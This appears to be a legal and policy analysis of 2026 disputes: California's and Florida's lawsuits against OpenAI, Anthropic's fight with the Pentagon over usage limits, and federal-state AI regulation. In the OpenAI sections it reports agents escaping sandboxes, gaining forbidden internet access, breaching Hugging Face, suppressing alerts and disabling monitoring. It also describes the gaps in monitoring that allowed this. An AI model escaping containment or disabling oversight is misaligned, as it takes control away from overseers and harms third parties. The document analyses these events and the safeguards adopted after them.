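On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes as interference with rights that a community shares.

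California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state says OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The passage does not name the policies, so it is unclear whether they include the Preparedness Framework. If they were unpublished, breaking them could show that OpenAI was careless, but it would show deception only if OpenAI had told the public that it followed them.

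OpenAI's own account supports part of the state's case. It acknowledged in August that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and that one of its teams had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May. It also calculated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated the model's abilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

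OpenAI has a possible defense. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's claim that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads". A court would have to examine the exact wording of each earlier assurance. "We monitor our models" could mislead people if OpenAI left whole categories of tests unmonitored, but "we monitor our highest-risk training runs" might be accurate.

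The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack, though in both accounts it did so only after the break-in. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI said in August that an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and that it then notified Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the break-in publicly.

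According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A large omission can be deceptive if a company presents its list of incidents as complete, though some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and leaving out minor faults is not misleading in itself. California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

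### The documents California uses, and SB 53

Some of the documents California uses are disclosures OpenAI made after the attack. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint refers to an October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and to a November research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. It also quotes a warning by current and former employees about irreversible loss of control.

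This use of OpenAI's reports could discourage companies from being candid. California's rules of evidence partly protect companies, because a plaintiff generally cannot use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. The rule does not generally protect what a company admits about its earlier conduct. OpenAI's statement that the monitors were not running is therefore riskier for it in court than its later strengthening of the sandboxes.

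The cover does not cite SB 53, and neither Boone nor Xinhua reports a claim under it. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But an SB 53 claim would raise the question of which models OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers. OpenAI wrote there that its procedures apply to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where those models might get around oversight. The model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal use only. A claim about OpenAI's public statements under the Unfair Competition Law would not raise this question, because that law covers what a business tells the public anywhere.

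### What California wants

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

How much OpenAI might have to pay depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted misleading communications instead, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

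A court order could matter more for safety than the money, because OpenAI can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes but would need the court's permission to change an order about monitoring. The court could also punish OpenAI for disobeying the order.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Other labs' difficulties may be relevant to whether OpenAI's testing was reasonable, but they cannot show that its statements about that testing were accurate.

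### Florida's case about marketing

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product and relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It also names Sam Altman as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed or approved the deception. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair practices. Two are for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance.

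Florida alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and advertised it as a reliable helper for almost anything, including health care and running a 2,000-acre farm. OpenAI did not mention in the advertisements that ChatGPT could be wrong. The state contrasts the advertisements with an international study that found AI chatbots made errors in about 45 percent of answers about the news. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters.

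Florida argues in its complaint that its courts have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit foundation partly because the foundation publishes the Model Specifications, OpenAI's rules for how its products should behave. A state can therefore cite a published policy as one ground for bringing a parent organization into court.

Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, an explainer on a class-action website, says the violation must be willful, which includes cases where a company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Boone reports that by November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. The company responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

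Florida can more easily connect OpenAI's statements to ordinary customers, who saw the advertisements and used the product but mostly won't have read about OpenAI's testing environments. But advertisements contain more boasting, which courts often excuse, whereas a statement that a company monitors its tests is either true or false.

### What a state must prove

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that a particular person believed the statement and lost money. Under Florida's deceptive-practices law, the state must similarly show that a practice was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Florida's fraud claim is harder to prove, because the state must show that OpenAI knew a statement was false and that someone relied on it and suffered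 harm.

To prove its public nuisance claim, California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, but it doesn't have to show that OpenAI made a false statement. It could therefore continue with the claim even if a judge found all of OpenAI's assurances too vague to deceive. Public statements can still help prove a nuisance, as they did in 2017, when a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous.

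OpenAI might argue that its safety publications are contributions to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than commercial speech such as advertising. Nike made this argument in a case about its suppliers' factories. After critics accused the suppliers of mistreating workers, Nike defended the factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. A Californian named Marc Kasky sued, saying that the defense contained false statements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to an audience that included potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

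No court decided whether Nike's statements were false, but the ruling suggests that a company can't avoid California's deception laws just by putting its claims in a policy document or blog post. OpenAI could reply that it writes its framework for regulators and researchers, not customers. That argument would be harder to make about a post that assures users a new model is safe.

Another defense is that a statement was puffery, meaning it was too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite company's promise of "crystal clear" pictures as puffery, but treated the company's claim to offer 50 channels as a factual statement that customers could hold it to. The Hewlett-Packard ruling on ethics codes rested on a similar distinction between aspirations and facts.

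Phrasing a statement as an opinion does not always protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The statement may mislead investors, who would expect the company to have a better basis for it. An AI company that says it believes its safeguards are adequate could face the same objection if it has not tested them.

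The table applies these distinctions to statements in the two disputes and in the Preparedness Framework. The last column is a judgment about how strong the vagueness defense would be.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Vagueness defense |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" (quoted by Florida) | Aspiration | Strong |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (quoted by Florida) | Boast | Fairly strong, but weaker if the advertisement also recommends a risky use |
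| OpenAI "won't deploy" very capable models until it has built safeguards (Preparedness Framework) | Promise | Moderate; the promise could mislead if OpenAI never meant to keep it |
| OpenAI tests experimental models under constant oversight (as California describes its assurances) | Fact | Weak, if OpenAI's own words were that specific |

A state can use deceptive-practice law more effectively against a company's claims about its current practices than against its promises about future ones. A company that sincerely promises to pause and then changes its mind has probably not deceived anyone in the legal sense. The state has a much stronger case if the company keeps advertising the promise after deciding to abandon it.

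### What caused the training pauses

OpenAI changed its practices several times between the attack and California's lawsuit. These changes are a better test than the lawsuit of whether OpenAI's framework affected its conduct.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
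| 7 August | Paused work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might have Critical cyber ability |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, a hold on its largest planned run, and a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety requirements were in place |
| Late September | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model had reached the live internet |

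There is some evidence that the framework caused the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development "as required by the company's preparedness framework". Forlini also noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

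The dates suggest, however, that the attack prompted the pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, but OpenAI only concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the threshold. The pause also covered the company's latest models in general, not just Astra. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its systems more secure.

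The framework also did not require such a pause, because its halt at the Critical level ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls on the same day as the finding about Astra, and OpenAI paused only the work that did not yet meet them. The document called the framework "a guide" for planning what the company would do. The model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the framework does not require a halt at that level.

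The attack therefore explains the two-week pause better than the framework does, while the framework probably explains the special restrictions on Astra. Both may have contributed to the hold on the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. Even the restrictions on Astra are uncertain evidence that the framework had an effect, since a company that had just lost control of hundreds of agents might have restricted a more capable model without it.

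The September pause had a clearer cause. On 20 September a model that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI stopped the model's training run and later paused other work with its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) adds that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

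A written safety argument other than the Preparedness Framework seems to have affected OpenAI's conduct here. Once the model had reached the internet, the company could no longer rely on an argument that it couldn't. A safety case with explicit assumptions can therefore give a company a more definite reason to stop than a capability threshold, which may take weeks of testing and debate to apply. The embarrassment of another public incident may also have influenced the decision to stop. OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October.

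### The rewrite and the November safeguards

After the attack, OpenAI promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework. By 18 August, it had decided that the framework needed to change. The company said it would bring together its new safeguards across training and release, and take more account of the environments in which models operate. The framework had concentrated on what a model could do, but the attack showed that where and how OpenAI ran a model also mattered.

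OpenAI had already introduced a rule for when its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they "are expected to pause the activity". This leaves less room for judgment than the framework's threshold, although "expected" is weaker than "must".

On 18 November, two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for research, for use by its own staff and for public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), said that training takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.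 Staff can also order a research job to halt, and the model's output must then stop within 35 seconds.

An automatic stop is a stronger commitment than a promise to consider stopping, because it takes effect before an executive can weigh the delay. OpenAI can still change the system or switch it off. But it has now told the public that its training is offline and that its monitoring covers every internal use with tools. These are statements of fact about its present conduct, so OpenAI would find it hard to defend them as aspirations if they proved false.

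## Anthropic's published limits and the Pentagon

Anthropic's main dispute of 2026 was over limits it had placed on a customer, whereas the lawsuits against OpenAI concerned what the company had told the public about itself. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and in the same week it dropped its commitment to pause.

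### What the contract said

In a usage policy, the customer promises the company not to use its models in certain ways. By publishing the policy, the company also commits to the public that it will not sell its models for those uses. The company can waive the customer's promise in a private contract, and the public may never find out.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

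Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so only the military could tell whether it was keeping its promise. Anthropic also could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

The limits were in place for about two years without causing trouble. During that time the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

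### The demand and the refusal

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

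Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would ever have a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

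Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

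### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military uses

The government's main argument was about who should make military decisions. Michael's memo accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" by adding restrictions that went beyond the law. Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people should decide what the military does, "not unelected tech executives". Michael also said Anthropic had stated in December that officers who needed an exception to a limit would have to call the company in real time. A commander can hardly plan around permission that a company might refuse. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

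Anthropic replied that it accepted the Department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

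Anthropic had a stronger case on autonomous weapons than on surveillance, because a manufacturer is well placed to judge what its product cannot safely do. Its surveillance limit rested on a political judgment that the law permits too much. The Department did not have to accept either judgment, since it could buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed that. The argument about democratic control therefore justifies only ending the contract, and the government needed another reason for the designation. In court, the government added that its ordinary purchasing powers might not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Judge Rita Lin replied that Michael had not given this reason in his memo and that ordinary rules appeared to cover subcontractors.

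### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin heard the case about that law in San Francisco. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a system. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can hear challenges under that law.

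| 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | Washington | Left the other designation in force while it considered the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the other designation by 2–1 |

Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The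 government has also appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

### Whether the published position helped in court

Taking the dispute public helped Anthropic in the San Francisco case. Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of the evidence came from Michael, who had written that Anthropic became a greater risk as it acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* had already noted in the spring that Anthropic's public disagreement strengthened its case.

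The government argued that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the Department had worked under the same limits for two years and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The age of the limits was therefore useful evidence. If Anthropic had introduced them in January 2026, the government could have argued more easily that the limits themselves alarmed it.

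The Constitution protected Anthropic's public argument, not its usage policy. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that retaliating against a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically retaliation for speech. A company that published a usage policy and then refused the Department in private would have a weaker claim than Anthropic's.

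Anthropic's limits counted against it in the D.C. Circuit. When the court refused to suspend the supply-chain risk designation in April, it described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

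The September ruling depended on the meaning of a few verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skillful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so an open restriction in a contract could count as a supply-chain risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor "willing and able to enforce" limits the Department considers unreasonable is certain to qualify as a risk.

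If the ruling stands, a supplier that refuses to waive its limits takes on legal risk. A company that published the same limits as Anthropic but waived them whenever an official asked would be safer. Schelling's point that a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way applies less well when the other side can punish the negotiator as a warning to others.

### Whether publicity made it harder to yield

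In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, including in surveillance and autonomous weapons. He discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Each public statement made a retreat more embarrassing, as with Fearon's audience costs. Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

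Anthropic's concessions fit this explanation. The company gave up most of its restrictions in private talks and kept the two that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was defending in public. But Amodei may have defended those two because he cared about them most, in which case Anthropic might have kept them without any publicity.

Publicity also made the consequences of holding firm worse for Anthropic, since Michael cited its statements to the press as a reason for the designation. It restricted Hegseth too. While Michael was still trading drafts with Amodei, Hegseth had announced that the Department's position would "never waver" and that his decision was final. Lin thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. Both sides may have been more flexible in private than their public statements allowed.

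### Whether the limits restrained the government

The Department accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, so the usage policy may have bound it during that time. No public evidence shows whether the military obeyed the policy, because Anthropic could not check. When the Department no longer wanted the limits, it ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Even Lin's March injunction allowed the Department to change suppliers. The limits never prevented the government from using another company's model for surveillance.

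The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, in April the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and White House officials talked with Amodei about further collaboration. Officials seem to have moderated their treatment of Anthropic because they wanted its models. A less capable supplier with the same usage policy could not count on similar treatment.

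Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make other contractors more cautious about publicizing disputes with the Department. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation does not require them to stop entirely, but some may do so to avoid trouble.

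### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected, but it also published red lines that sound almost identical to Anthropic's, against mass domestic surveillance and against using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it released mostly tied these limits to existing laws and the Department's own policies. After public criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

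OpenAI also said it would run the models on cloud servers, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic had lost.

Anthropic's limits applied whatever the law said, but the company had no way to detect a violation. OpenAI might notice a violation, but any limit that depends on the Department's policy becomes weaker if the Department changes that policy. The difference that mattered to the Department was in the contract terms, so a comparison of only the two companies' published principles would have missed it.

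### Two decisions in one week

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the commitment to pause took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Two days later, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use.

| | Commitment to pause | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic had to do | Stop its own development if safeguards fell short | Refuse two uses of its models |
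| Immediate cost of keeping it | None | The military agreement, and possibly much more |
| Possible later cost | Falling far behind rivals | Loss of government and contractor business |
| Source of pressure | Competition in general | A named official with a deadline |
| How Anthropic could drop it | Revise its own policy | Sign the Department's terms |

Cost explains the contrast only if we look beyond that week. The military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's reported yearly revenue of nearly $20 billion. But Hegseth had already threatened much broader sanctions, which Anthropic later estimated could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value. The company risked this loss to keep its limits, while dropping a promise to pause training that was not yet costing it anything. Its choice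 makes more sense if it expected a pause to do more damage in the end, since rivals that kept training might gain a lasting lead rather than just the Pentagon's business.

Both decisions were public, so visibility alone does not explain why Anthropic revised its RSP but did not accept Hegseth's terms before the deadline. The difference was in how people would have interpreted each concession. Anthropic could present the new RSP as a considered revision, since no model had yet forced it to pause, whereas accepting Hegseth's terms before the deadline would have looked like giving in to a threat.

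For that reason, having a specific adversary probably mattered more. Giving in would have shown the Department, and every other powerful customer, that threats work on Anthropic, while dropping the commitment to pause showed nobody how to win further concessions. Hegseth's public ultimatum may therefore have made Anthropic less willing to compromise.

The Department needed Anthropic's consent because of the contract, but the contract does not explain why Anthropic withheld it. If Anthropic had done nothing that week, both promises would have remained in place. Nobody had a reason under the contract to hold Anthropic to its limits, since the other party wanted them removed.

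More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Consumers were more supportive, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over OpenAI's own deal. AI companies recruit from the same small group of people, so Anthropic's leaders could reasonably have expected to lose staff if they had yielded. Most of these reactions came after Anthropic's decision, so they could have influenced it only if the leaders had predicted them.

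A simpler explanation is that Anthropic kept the limits because its leaders still believed in them, and dropped its promise to pause alone because they no longer thought that was wise. Karnofsky had spent a year arguing that a unilateral pause was a bad idea, while Amodei was still publicly defending the limits. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will accept large losses for a principle its leaders hold, but weak evidence that a published limit would have bound them if they had changed their minds.

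## Whether regulators are held to what they or the companies published

The Defense Department worked under Anthropic's limits for two years, then demanded that the company drop them. Companies plan around what officials say and tolerate, and sometimes they want a court to hold officials to it. A company's policy can also constrain officials if lawmakers make it the standard that everyone has to meet.

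### When a court holds a government to its word

American agencies must follow their own binding rules while those rules are in force. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), regulations left an Italian immigrant's deportation case to the judgment of an immigration board, but he alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to be deported that included his name. The Supreme Court ruled that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations were in force, and ordered a hearing on the allegation. Accardi eventually lost because the judge who heard the evidence found that the board had reached its own decision.

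Guidance, by contrast, may not bind the regulator that issues it. During a gas shortage in the 1970s, the Federal Power Commission announced which customers it thought pipelines should cut off first. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), an appeals court treated this as a statement of policy that bound nobody, so the Commission would have to justify the policy each time it applied it.

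Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person relied on, but it rarely works against the US government. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He relied on their outdated answer and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court refused to order the payments, because only Congress can authorize spending from the Treasury.

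An agency that changes course must at least consider the people who relied on its old policy. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in *DHS v. Regents* (2020), partly because the department had ignored how these people had built their lives around the program. The memo creating the program said it conferred no rights, but the Court didn't think this excused the department from considering their reliance on it. The department could still end the program if it gave better reasons.

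English courts can go further and enforce the promise itself. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, moved into a care home after her health authority promised that she could live there for life. The authority later decided to close the home. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise was so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. The authority had made a clear promise to a few people, and keeping it would only have cost money.

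The table applies these rules to imaginary claims by an AI company.

| Rule | Claim that might succeed | Claim that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies follow binding rules | The Commerce Department suspended a model without the hearing its own regulations require | The department may not change those regulations |
| Guidance does not bind | The department cited its guidance but gave no other reason for its decision | The department must follow guidance that favors the company |
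| Estoppel rarely works | An official's written assurance left the company without fair warning of a fine | The assurance exempts the company from a statute |
| Agencies weigh reliance | The department ignored what the company had spent to comply with the old policy | The old policy must continue |
| English law protects some expectations | A regulator broke a specific written promise to the company without a good enough public reason | A minister's speech about light regulation was such a promise |

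A company therefore has little legal power to make a government keep to a general policy announced to a whole industry, which is the form AI policy usually takes.

### The American order that disappeared

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including how they protected its weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The rule in *Regents* could not have prevented the revocation, because it applies to agencies and the Supreme Court does not count the President as one. Like most executive orders, Biden's order also stated that it created no enforceable rights.

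A regulation would have been harder to remove. The Commerce Department proposed one in September 2024 to make the reports routine, but never completed it. To repeal a final rule, the new administration would have had to publish the repeal, invite comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the order. California uses it to define a frontier model in SB 53, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

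By then the Trump administration had partly reversed itself. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, then shifted their attitude after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In May the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach of rapid innovation without guardrails.

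On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of models before release. In *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the National Security Agency administers the tests and that the benchmarks are classified. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), Skadden, another law firm, advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access when planning a release. It also notes the order's continuity with the voluntary testing commitments that companies made to Biden in 2023.

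Although the review was voluntary, it soon changed OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.6. The company had intended to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounted to licensing in practice. OpenAI would have struggled to challenge the restriction in court because it had agreed to the request and no binding rule limited what officials could ask for.

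The standards are also hard to see. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing its review framework, which annoyed smaller labs. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). A company can hardly prove that officials departed from a standard it has never seen. Showing that a model passed the company's own published tests does not help much either, because the government is using different ones. Anthropic's safeguards and framework did not prevent the Commerce Department from suspending Fable 5 in June.

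In early December the SI Force, the White House body that oversees policy on the most advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that had cut its testing staff in January 2025 because the federal government no longer seemed interested would have had to rebuild the team within two years of cutting it, and would have had no legal claim against anyone.

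### Washington against the states

In December 2025 Trump signed an order on state AI laws that promised action to "check the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States", according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The Commerce Department was to identify such laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to a new litigation team at the Justice Department.

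A company that took the order as a promise of relief from state AI laws would have been disappointed. Zhang and colleagues explain that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress, and California's SB 53 came into force a few weeks after the order.

The administration did challenge Colorado's AI law, the only one the order had named, when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against it on 24 April (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). The law concerns discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department argued that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Under the law, it said, companies would have to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while some discrimination meant to promote diversity was excused. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins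 xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought the move might encourage challenges to other state laws. But an equal protection argument is of little use against SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk.

Congress came closer to overriding the states, then moved away from it:

- The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock judged it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this clause made it harmful overall.
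- Its sponsors narrowed the clause over seven weeks and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes it as barring new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI.
- A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, though it gave the government power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
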